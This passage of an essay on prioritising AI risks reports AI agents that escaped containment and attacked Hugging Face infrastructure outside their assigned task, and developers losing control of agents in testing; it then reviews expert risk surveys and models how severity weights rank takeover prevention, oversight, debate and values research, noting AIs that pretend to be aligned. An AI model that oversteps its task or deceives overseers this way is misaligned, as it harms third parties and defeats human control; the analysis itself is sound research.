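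Security specialists such as Dan Guido, whom Klonick quotes, saw the intrusion as a failure of containment. A Cloud Security Alliance essay compares it to an industrial accident that spreads into the surrounding community. OpenAI's later tests give this view considerable support. When the company ran the same kind of evaluation with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

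Better containment might have stopped the agents, but its absence doesn't explain why they attacked. METR found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Others refused, and a few tried to stop it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later concluded that misaligned strategies had driven it. The intrusion was therefore a failure of both security and alignment. Klonick and CNAS both want mandatory incident reporting, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks.

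### How well the warning worked

A warning is most useful when people are surprised by it, blame the right thing, turn against whatever makes a larger disaster likely, and still have time to act. The intrusion best met the second of these conditions, because OpenAI identified its own models as the source within days of Hugging Face's announcement and kept records that outsiders could examine. Investigators have had far less evidence about the origin of COVID-19.

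The intrusion surprised people outside OpenAI more than some of those inside. One employee told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while", according to CNAS. California says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar incidents within weeks, according to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures*. Those reports may have kept politicians interested, but a long series of them could make the next escape seem normal.

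The response did much less to slow the development of more capable AI. OpenAI's pause covered only some training and lasted two weeks, although the largest run stayed on hold for longer. The company expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and it gave Hugging Face access to its models for defence. Hugging Face's chief executive called for every defender to have broad access to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted a similar reaction, that people would respond to a dangerous AI by wanting better AI. This reaction may be sensible for preventing cyberattacks, but it gives companies another reason to build stronger systems.

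There may not be much time to do more. Hobbhahn told the Senate that companies could build fully automated AI researchers within two years. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed none of the proposed laws.

### What one incident says about future failures

The intrusion did so little damage that even a tiny lasting improvement in safety would make up for it. The much larger disaster in the earlier break-even table would offset its own harm only if people's reaction cut later expected loss by a tenth. Nothing in the response to the intrusion shows an improvement that large. People might also react very differently to thousands of deaths than to five stolen datasets.

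A single case can't settle much, even about whether failures bring some correction. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that serious failures bring correction 80 per cent or 30 per cent of the time. If one failure leads to correction, the chance that the higher rate is right rises from 50 to 73 per cent. But if there was a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would have made similar changes anyway because of Astra, the figure rises only to 56 per cent.

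The intrusion also got far more attention than most failures do. Suppose the reaction to it reduced a later expected loss of 0.10 by 1 per cent, a gain of 0.001. If it was one of 80 failures and the others changed nothing, the average gain was about 0.00001 per failure. An analyst who assumed every future failure would bring the full gain of 0.001 would overstate the average by a factor of 80.

The gain also depends on which threats the reforms address. Monitoring and isolation help against AI systems that defy their developers, but they do little about the lock-in of flawed values. If the later expected loss is 0.10, with 0.06 from takeover and 0.04 from lock-in, reforms that cut the loss from takeover by 5 per cent reduce the total by only 3 per cent.

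A company's response to small failures that do no harm outside it would be a better test of whether it has learned. The outage on 4 July was one such failure, and OpenAI restarted its tests within days. If OpenAI now stopped after a similar outage and found out what its agents were doing, that would be stronger evidence that it has learned than another hearing.

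## What experts have estimated about probability and severity

In late 2025, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause harm by 2030, and how severe that harm would be. They published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The study had three rounds, and 214 people finished all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk got between 34 and 163 ratings.

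For each risk, the experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by misaligned AI.

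| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misaligned AI | Not in the top five | About 17% | 9% |

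The panel estimated that, if nothing changes, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic efforts, five stay above 10 per cent and none falls below 5 per cent. The five are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

Combining these probabilities into a single figure would be a mistake. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, but the researchers did not ask about the combined chance and think catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and competition between developers is mostly a cause of other harms. The panel may also be more worried than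 AI experts in general, since some members volunteered and all rated their own specialities.

The fall between the two scenarios gives a rough idea of how far people could reduce each risk. For weapons and cyberattacks, the fall is about 43 per cent. But the experts may have imagined quite different policies, and the figure covers everything companies and governments might do rather than a fixed amount of work on one alignment agenda.

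### What counts as catastrophic

The top severity level on the scale that MIT FutureTech published is extremely broad. An outcome qualifies if it causes at least a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, or if it involves an "existential threat to humanity", a total surveillance state or authoritarian lock-in. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody therefore gets the same rating as human extinction, even if the economy recovers within a year. This means the study's ratings don't separate recoverable catastrophes from existential ones.

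Axios reported in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) that there is about a 20 per cent chance that, within five years, AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". Readers could easily miss that some of the experts behind that figure may have been thinking mainly about financial harm.

The researchers acknowledge that the examples within a level may not be equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths. The financial threshold doesn't match the deaths either. At the US government's value of roughly $10 million per life, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the million deaths on the same level. (The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Raising it left a gap, so a loss of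 $50 billion doesn't belong to any level.)

One expert asked what the harm should be compared with. Some formulas for estimating kidney function make certain patients look healthier than they are, so they are less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover. The choice of comparison determines whether the formula's harm is the total number of deaths or only the deaths beyond those that would have happened without it.

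The scale also has no category for harm to AI systems. The researchers told experts to adapt the human rights category, which many found difficult, and they left AI welfare out of their main charts. A peaceful, prosperous federation that mistreated a trillion conscious AI workers would score very low for severity on this scale.

### Averages and risk matrices

The average severity scores hide most of the differences that matter for a severity weight. The top five scores are nearly tied, within 0.05 points of one another. Experts gave misaligned AI a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, about 17 per cent compared with 12.8 per cent, but false information has the higher average because they expected it to do more harm at levels below catastrophic.

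An average treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no larger than the step from negligible to minor. Suppose one expert splits the points equally between substantial and severe harm, and another gives 62.5 points to catastrophic harm and 37.5 to negligible harm. Both averages are 3.5, although the first expert sees no chance of catastrophe and the second thinks it is more likely than not.

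Risk matrices have a similar fault. A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and severity along the other, and people usually treat risks in the same cell as equally serious. Suppose one cell covers disasters that have a probability between 5 and 15 per cent and would kill more than a million people. The first two invented risks below both belong in that cell.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Severity band | Expected deaths |
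|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 1.6 million | Catastrophic | 96,000 |
| B | 12% | 800 million | Catastrophic | 96 million |
| C | 60% | 900,000 | Severe | 540,000 |

Risk B has a thousand times the expected deaths of risk A. Risk C has more than five times the expected deaths of risk A, but a funder who started with the most severe band would deal with A first.

The differences in severity within a cell of the matrix are far larger for someone who counts future generations. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, extinction is about six billion times as severe as a disaster that kills 1.6 million people and allows a full recovery. Extra bands for larger death tolls would help, but the matrix would also need to record whether civilisation can recover.

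MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots the Delphi results by expected severity and likelihood of significant harm instead of sorting them into cells, which avoids the problem of wide bands. But both measures come from the same 100 points, so a risk that experts think is more likely to do serious harm scores higher on both, and multiplying the two would count its probability twice.

### Surveys that separate or merge the outcomes

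The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to estimate the chances of catastrophe and extinction separately. It defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years, and extinction as an outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

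The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report median probabilities of catastrophe caused by AI of 12 per cent for experts and 2.1 per cent for superforecasters. The medians for extinction were 3 and 0.38 per cent. Asking about both outcomes gives information about severity that a question about catastrophe alone would have missed. Dividing one median by the other is crude, but it suggests that experts expected about a quarter of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters a little under a fifth.

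The tournament's two questions still leave out permanent disempowerment. An AI takeover that killed nobody would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction.

In October 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked them about extinction and disempowerment together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean was about 16 per cent, because some respondents gave much higher figures.

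Nobody can tell how much of that 5 per cent is the chance of extinction. Greenblatt estimated that a quarter of AI takeovers would lead to extinction. If the same proportion applies here, the chance of extinction is 1.25 per cent, and if the proportion is nine tenths, the chance is 4.5 per cent. For someone who thinks comfortable disempowerment is no great loss, the expected loss is more than three times as large at the higher figure.

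These figures are now mostly of historical interest. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The tournament's successor, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe as large as the one the tournament asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives experts' answers under two scenarios for 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

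| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 10% |

Experts' views about the whole century therefore depend heavily on how fast AI improves in the next few years. Even the 1 per cent figure for 2030 is far below the 21.5 per cent that the Delphi panel gave for dangerous capabilities, but the two questions are hardly comparable. To count as a catastrophe, an event has to kill more than 800 million people in LEAP, but in the Delphi study it can kill a million or just cost a lot of money.

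LEAP also asked about an outcome closer to lock-in, whether two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert gives this a roughly 25 per cent chance if progress is rapid. However, the severity of lock-in depends almost entirely on how long it lasts, and a government that is authoritarian in 2040 might fall in 2050.

Experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight in their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, and their accuracy so far doesn't show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall.

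### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts gave different respondents different versions of its extinction question. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Loss of control is one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the general question. Mentioning a specific cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

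The same survey asked when AI would be able to do everything humans do. The forecast reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 when the question was about tasks, and in 2116 when it was about occupations. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by a real difference between the two.

Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are used to numbers and might be less easily swayed, but the difference between, say, 3 and 5 per cent is still too small to read much into.

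Estimates also depend on who answers. The audience at an event at Harvard gave a median of 50 per cent in response to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several possible reasons: people interested in the subject chose to attend, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, the question had an extra phrase about AI development continuing unimpeded, and AI had improved a lot since 2023. There is no way to tell how much each contributed.

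Asking people how concerned they are creates a different ambiguity. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but Grace and colleagues accept that their results can't show whether respondents thought it especially harmful or merely especially likely. The Delphi panel also chose its top three concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24 on that list but twentieth for severity.

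Readers can also misunderstand a careful question afterwards. An early summary in *Introducing LEAP* said the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panel had been asked to forecast what share of its members would describe progress as rapid at that point. If every member were certain that 23 per cent would call it rapid, they would see no chance of a majority doing so. The institute corrected the summary after a reader complained.

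Published lists of people's "p(doom)", their probability of disaster from AI, combine estimates of different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Its list gives 46 per cent for Paul Christiano, which was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future. His estimate for AI takeover was less than half that, so his entry depends heavily on which outcome is listed.

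### Which inputs anyone has estimated

Surveys have produced plenty of probabilities but almost nothing on how much of the future's value each outcome would destroy.

| Input to a severity-weighted ranking | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each outcome | Several large surveys and tournaments | Separate figures for disempowerment and lock-in |
| Number of deaths | The split between catastrophe and extinction, and a few researchers' guesses about takeover | Surveys about deaths in a takeover |
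| Chance that civilisation fails to recover | Individual estimates from 0.1 to 90 per cent | Estimates for disasters that leave hostile AI running |
| Value lost if people survive without control or under flawed values | A few philosophers' personal judgements | Any survey of experts |
| How far research reduces each risk | The Delphi panel's scenario with pragmatic efforts | Figures for particular alignment agendas |

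Even the probabilities are opinions, because nobody can measure the rate of AI takeovers the way they can measure the rate of car crashes. But people agree on what would make a forecast of extinction right or wrong, while a severity weight also depends on moral views that no observation could settle.

Surveys could still be much better if they separated factual questions from moral ones. Researchers could ask how likely people are to be alive a century after an AI takeover, how well they would live, and whether they could ever regain control. They could then ask the same respondents how good or bad each outcome would be. Readers who disagreed with the respondents' values could substitute their own and still use the forecasts.

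## How severity weights reorder alignment agendas

Three funders who agree on every probability and on how much each kind of research achieves could still each put a different kind first if they weight severity differently. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

All three funders give AI takeover a 10 per cent chance, made up of 3 per cent for a takeover that kills everyone and 7 per cent for one that leaves survivors. They put flawed-value lock-in at 10 per cent and a recoverable catastrophe at 20 per cent. Each has the same sum to spend on one of three agendas. Takeover prevention would cut both takeover risks by 10 per cent (cuts are proportional, so 3 per cent would fall to 2.7). Research on AI values and moral deliberation would cut the risk of lock-in by 20 per cent, and misuse safeguards would cut the risk of a recoverable catastrophe by 30 per cent.

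The funders differ only in their severity weights.

| Outcome | Probability | Two-class weight | Graded weight | Present-lives weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with extinction | 3% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Takeover with survivors | 7% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Flawed-value lock-in | 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 20% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The two-class funder gives existential catastrophes full weight and doesn't think lock-in is one. The 0.01 allows for a small chance that recovery fails. The graded funder thinks lock-in would destroy half of the future's value. The present-lives funder counts only people alive today, and expects 30 per cent of them to die in a takeover with survivors and 10 per cent in a recoverable catastrophe. The 0.05 is for the harm a bad regime would do within their lifetimes.

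Each agenda's score is the product of probability, severity and the proportional cut, as in the benefit formula. For example, takeover prevention scores 0.1 × (0.03 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.9) = 0.0093 on the graded weights.

| Agenda | Two-class | Graded | Present-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover prevention | 0.0100 | 0.0093 | 0.0051 |
| AI values and moral deliberation | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| Misuse safeguards | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0060 |

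A different agenda leads under each set of weights, and the margins vary widely. Takeover prevention scores about 17 times as much as the next agenda under the two-class weights. Values research leads by only 8 per cent under the graded weights, and misuse safeguards lead by 18 per cent under the present-lives weights.

### Where the lead changes

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves everything else alone.

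| Weights | Input | Starting value | Lead changes at | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class | Weight of lock-in | 0 | 0.50 | Values research |
| Graded | Weight of lock-in | 0.50 | 0.465 | Takeover prevention |
| Graded | Probability of lock-in | 10% | 9.3% | Takeover prevention |
| Graded | Cut in lock-in | 20% | 18.6% | Takeover prevention |
| Graded | Weight of recoverable catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.17 | Misuse safeguards |
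| Present-lives | Weight of takeover with survivors | 0.30 | 0.43 | Takeover prevention |
| Present-lives | Weight of recoverable catastrophe | 0.10 | 0.085 | Takeover prevention |
| Present-lives | Probability of recoverable catastrophe | 20% | 17% | Takeover prevention |
| Present-lives | Weight of lock-in | 0.05 | 0.30 | Values research |

The two-class result, which looks the most secure, depends on not counting lock-in as an existential catastrophe. If the funder moved the cut-off to include lock-in, lock-in's weight would rise from 0 to 1, and values research would score 0.0200, twice the score of takeover prevention. Under the present-lives weights, a different agenda leads if the typical recoverable catastrophe kills fewer than 680 million people, rather than the 800 million that a weight of 0.10 implies.

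Someone who isn't sure which weights are right might average the scores. With equal confidence in all three sets, takeover prevention gets 0.0081, values research 0.0037 and misuse safeguards 0.0024. Takeover prevention comes first even though it leads on only one set, because it never does very badly. Someone torn between the two-class and graded weights would need to be 93 per cent confident in the graded ones before values research came out ahead. (Setting extinction at 1 on every view favours the present-lives weights here.)

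### Which weights favour which research

Real agendas are less tidy than the three in the example, but most of them depend heavily on one or two weights.

| Agenda | Main use | Weights that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of stronger models | Preventing takeover | Both kinds of takeover |
| Interpretability | Finding AI systems that hide their aims | Both kinds of takeover |
| Correctable AI | Preventing takeover and undoing mistakes that people notice | Takeover, and lock-in if people would want to correct it |
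| AI character and values | Better decisions by people and by AI | Lock-in and takeover with survivors |
| Misuse safeguards | Preventing AI-assisted attacks | Recoverable catastrophe |

Oversight research looks for ways to judge work that people couldn't do themselves. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes several methods. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human picks the winner, on the assumption that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which can end up better at the task than the supervisor.

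Oversight and interpretability would help mostly by preventing takeovers. In the example, takeovers that leave survivors account for 7 of the 10 percentage points of takeover risk. Lowering their weight from 1 to 0.3 roughly halves the value of the work, so the odds of extinction matter more to the present-lives funder than to Greenblatt.

Correctable AI, which people can stop or retrain, is meant mainly to prevent takeover. The essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets two main goals, one of which is to avoid a takeover that flagrantly violates human intentions and interests. It rejects the stricter standard that AI must be fit to hold almost unlimited power. The essay's lower standard makes most sense if takeover has a high weight and lock-in a low one. Correctability would also help against a lock-in that people wanted to undo, but people in the happy federation would not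 want to undo theirs.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives flawed futures more weight, which makes value alignment more important. It distinguishes value-aligned AI, which wants to do good, from correctable AI and from control, which stops an AI from doing harm even if it tries. One reason for the added importance is that leaders will rely on AI advice, and an adviser with good values might talk them out of a bad decision. Value alignment might also make a takeover less terrible, for example if the AI left people a flourishing society on Earth and took only distant resources.

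MacAskill concedes that this last hope is limited, since an AI that escaped every attempt to align and control it probably wouldn't have good values either. The two aims also conflict, because companies that fear losing control want models whose moral judgements are predictable, not models that keep rethinking them. Forethought still supports work on correctability and control, because it makes takeover less likely and gives people time to get the values right.

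MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, consider work on AI character among the most promising ways to improve the future. By character they mean an AI's stable dispositions, such as how honest, obedient or cooperative it is when a choice matters ethically. They take seriously the objection that competition and users' instructions will leave companies little freedom to choose an AI's character. They reply that successful companies already differ widely, and that the market puts hardly any pressure on how an AI behaves in rare events such as constitutional crises. Even a mild version of the objection could matter in the example, though, because takeover prevention ranks first under the graded weights if values research cuts lock-in by 18 per cent instead of 20.

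Misuse safeguards rank first if present lives matter most, or if recovery is much less certain than it looks. Like Beckstead, MacAskill worries that a disaster could have lasting effects on democracy. Misuse safeguards would rank first under the graded weights only if such effects raised the weight of a recoverable catastrophe from 0.01 to 0.17.

Misuse work ranks high in one survey of real research areas, but the ranking barely distinguishes between degrees of severity. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate 105 technical areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability, then multiplied the averages. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second, and oversight of AI agents came fourth. Both scored 4.67 for importance. The survey defined an area as important if it would significantly reduce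 the risk of "severe harm", which meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Extinction would kill 80 million times as many people as that threshold requires. We therefore can't tell from the equal scores whether the experts would still rate the two areas equally if they weighed extinction against smaller disasters.

### Whether the other inputs matter more

One could object that arguing about severity is a distraction, because estimates of probability and tractability may be wrong by much larger factors. Raising the weight of lock-in from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies its importance by ten, but nobody knows the effect of moral deliberation research to within a factor of ten.

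Forethought argues that tractability varies less than importance does. Suppose each doubling of the resources spent on a problem solves 10 per cent of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to make the same progress. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy. Most problems that seem tractable at all should therefore differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100.

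A hundredfold range is still wide, but severity can vary even more across moral views. Relative to extinction, a pandemic that kills 50 million people is about a million times as severe for someone who counts only people alive today as for someone who also counts 10^16 future lives.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction from AI. Dividing both takeover probabilities in the example by eight doesn't change which agenda leads under any of the three sets of weights. Takeover prevention still leads under the two-class weights, with 0.00125 against 0.0006 for misuse safeguards, and its rivals lead by more under the other two.

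Doubling the takeover probabilities has the opposite effect, because takeover prevention then ranks first under every set of weights. If the split between extinction and survivors stays the same, the three funders choose three different agendas when the total chance of takeover is between 0.6 and 10.8 per cent. The example's 10 per cent is near the top of that range. Above 11.8 per cent, all three choose takeover prevention and have no practical reason to argue about weights.

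The objection is stronger for tractability. If takeover prevention cut the risk by 12 per cent instead of 10, it would lead on all three sets of weights, and no one can estimate the effect of research to within two percentage points. When the scores are this close, evidence about which research works would be more useful than another argument about lock-in. Severity weights matter more when the scores are far apart, as they are for values research under the two-class and graded weights.

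### Weights that suit the person choosing them

A researcher who studies AI values could honestly give lock-in a weight of either 0.45 or 0.50. If the other graded weights stay the same, takeover prevention ranks first at 0.45 and the researcher's own field ranks first at 0.50. Takeover researchers are similarly tempted to count a merely flawed future as good enough. People may not notice that they are favoring their own field, because those who think an outcome is terrible are more likely to work on preventing it.

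O'Brien and colleagues couldn't rule out this kind of bias, because their survey was anonymous and they couldn't check whether people scored their own work higher. They recruited people who had first-authored important papers in each area and asked respondents to rate only areas they knew. This was a sensible way to find expertise, but many respondents were probably rating their own field as a result. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

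One safeguard is to choose the weights before anyone lists the agendas. Another is to publish the switching points, so that readers can see whether a small change in a convenient weight would reverse the result. A harsher test is to halve the weight of the outcome that the leading agenda prevents and check whether that agenda still ranks first. On the graded weights, values research falls to 0.0050 and ranks below takeover prevention. On the present-lives weights, misuse safeguards fall to 0.0030 and also rank below takeover prevention. On the two-class weights, takeover prevention falls to 0.0050 but still ranks first, since the next highest score is 0.0006. The halving test can't detect bias in the zero weight for lock-in, though, and that zero might suit a takeover researcher.

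### Agendas that serve several threat models

Research often affects several risks, although the example links each agenda to only one. MacAskill and Davidson imagine an AI that manages logistics for a multinational company and notices that a member of a doomsday cult is ordering DNA and laboratory equipment. The AI alerts the authorities if developers trained it to be a good citizen, but does nothing if they trained it only to do its job. In another case, a general planning a coup tells an AI to make a new regiment loyal to him alone, and the AI either obeys or refuses and reports him. The same work on AI character could therefore prevent a pandemic or a dictatorship.

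It might also make takeover less likely, for example by producing AI systems so risk-averse that they cooperate even if their goals are wrong. The evidence is thin. MacAskill and Davidson say alignment researchers have told them that good character training helped models generalise in more aligned ways, but they don't describe an experiment.

Alignment work can also have harmful side effects, since reliably loyal AI makes it easier for a regime to lock in its values. MacAskill and Davidson warn that if a military AI with admirable values sabotages an operation it considers unjust, the government may replace it with a rival model that follows orders.

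The next table adds some invented side effects to the original example.

| Agenda | Takeover | Lock-in | Recoverable catastrophe | Two-class score | Graded score | Present-lives score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover prevention | −10% | +5% | No effect | 0.0100 | 0.0068 | 0.0049 |
| AI values and moral deliberation | −3% | −20% | No effect | 0.0030 | 0.0128 | 0.0025 |
| Misuse safeguards | −1% | No effect | −30% | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.0065 |

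The leading agendas stay the same, but the case for values research is now much stronger. It leads under the graded weights whenever lock-in has a weight above 0.26, down from 0.465 before. Someone unsure whether to use the two-class or the graded weights now needs only 54 per cent confidence in the graded weights to prefer values research, down from 93 per cent.

Under both sets of weights that emphasise the long term, misuse safeguards do more good through their 1 per cent cut in takeover risk than through their 30 per cent cut in recoverable catastrophes. A funder who cares mainly about the long run should therefore prefer safeguards that would also catch an AI acting on its own, such as monitoring for dangerous activity, over those that work only against human criminals.

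### Work with little feedback

High severity weights tend to direct money towards work that nobody can check. Researchers can test within weeks whether a new filter stops people from getting help with a weapon, but they can't test whether a method would stop a superintelligent AI from taking over, and they may never learn whether a society's values were mistaken.

Vague threat models make this worse. *Threat Model Literature Review* criticises Carlsmith's account of power-seeking AI for not explaining how people would come to build such systems, which makes it hard to draw concrete research questions from it. Such work is at a disadvantage in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which counts an area as tractable only if $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". Finding out what a model knows but doesn't say scored 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for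 tractability. Five areas concerned with ethics, including the long-term consistency of an AI's ethics, received too few ratings for the researchers to rank them.

MacAskill replies that people should work on small, present-day versions of the problem. Alignment researchers already do this when they develop interpretability tools on current models, hoping the tools will work on later ones. People could likewise study which values to give today's AI, or settle who owns minerals from asteroids before anyone has to divide up other star systems. This gives researchers something to measure and builds a field of people who can take on the larger problem.

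But a small version of a threat may leave out whatever makes the large one dangerous. Shallow Review's *Character training and persona steering* classifies character training as aimed at the average case, not the worst one. Good behaviour in millions of ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how a model would behave during a coup.

*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that working on easily understood problems may do harm. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI while it has a problem they can see and understand. Solving that problem brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems they can't see. On this argument, making a hidden problem obvious is almost as good as solving it. A related list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the danger that AI that is bad at philosophy will lead people into catastrophic mistakes.

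This argument also depends on severity weights. Suppose takeover prevention makes companies release powerful AI sooner, and this raises the risk of lock-in. Under the graded weights, a rise of 18.6 per cent would cancel the work's entire benefit, but under the two-class weights no rise would reduce it, because lock-in has a weight of zero.

The essay attributes the main counterargument to Paul Christiano, who said that researchers may have to solve the visible problems first to gain the knowledge and skills they need for the hidden ones. One commenter was suspicious of any argument for withholding an improvement because other people might respond badly to it. He or she worried more that some popular methods make hidden problems worse, and gave training on human ratings as the main example. It is therefore more useful for funders to ask whether a method fixes the cause of bad behaviour or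 only teaches the AI to look good to its raters than to ask whether a problem is easy to see.

### A mixed portfolio

A funder who can't settle on one set of weights can split the budget among several agendas. Suppose the budget pays for four units of work. The first unit on any agenda has the effect given in the original example, and each further unit on the same agenda has half the effect of the one before. The table compares each allocation with the best one under the same weights.

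| Allocation | Two-class | Graded | Present-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four units of takeover prevention | 100% | 60% | 57% |
| Four units of values research | 0% | 65% | 11% |
| Four units of misuse safeguards | 6% | 4% | 68% |
| Two of takeover prevention, one of each other agenda | 83% | 85% | 88% |

The mixed allocation is never the best, but it always achieves at least 83 per cent of what the best one would. Calculating these percentages does not require comparing the size of a loss across moral views, because each column uses only one set of weights. The result depends heavily on diminishing returns. If every unit did as much as the first, the mixed allocation would achieve 52, 73 and 72 per cent of the best, and someone nearly certain of the two-class weights should then spend everything on takeover prevention.

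Large AI companies already spread their safety work across several areas. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists separate teams at Google DeepMind for oversight, interpretability, loss of control, and measures against misuse such as banning accounts. A company that sells AI to the public has practical reasons to do all of this work, whatever it thinks about the value of the future.

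The risk of correlated failures is a separate reason to diversify within takeover prevention. Dung and Mai point out that if ten safety techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion times. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten will fail together 10 per cent of the time, and a funder who pays for all ten will get no more protection than from one.

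Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They found that training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation share nearly all their weaknesses. A better pair is debate and representation engineering, an interpretability method that finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. An AI that only pretends to be aligned could fool representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Representation engineering would still work if the two debaters colluded. The one clear weakness the two techniques share is that an AI might learn the right behaviour in training and then generalise it dangerously. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

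Their comparison also includes "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. It shares few of the other techniques' weaknesses, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Companies are unlikely to accept that loss of capability, so Dung and Mai suggest public funding. The case for accepting it is much stronger for someone who gives every takeover a severity weight near 1 than for someone who thinks most survivors would live well.

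A researcher can't divide a career as easily as a funder can divide a budget. MacAskill thinks the ideal mix includes a lot of work on both survival and the quality of the future, so a person's choice between them will often depend on personal fit. Under the graded weights, values research has such a small lead that anyone more than 8 per cent better at takeover prevention should work on that instead.
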